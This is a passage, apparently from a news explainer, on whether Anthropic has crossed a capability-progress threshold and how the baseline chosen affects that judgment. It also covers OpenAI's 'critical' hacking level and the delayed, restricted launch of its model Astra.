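People can still disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's estimate that the pace of the company's progress has roughly doubled. But METR's range of estimates is too wide to settle whether it has fully doubled.

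The result could depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on average, but gained 13 a year in their fastest sustained period. If they now gain 20, progress is twice the old average but only about 1.5 times the fastest rate, which is the baseline Anthropic's policy uses. More data could narrow this disagreement because it is about a number, but it wouldn't settle which definition of AGI Brockman and Marcus should use.

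OpenAI has a comparable threshold for hacking ability. Axios reports that a model reaches the "critical" level if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. Before the launch, the company delayed Astra to add safety testing and limited its strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It could do both without deciding whether Astra was generally intelligent.
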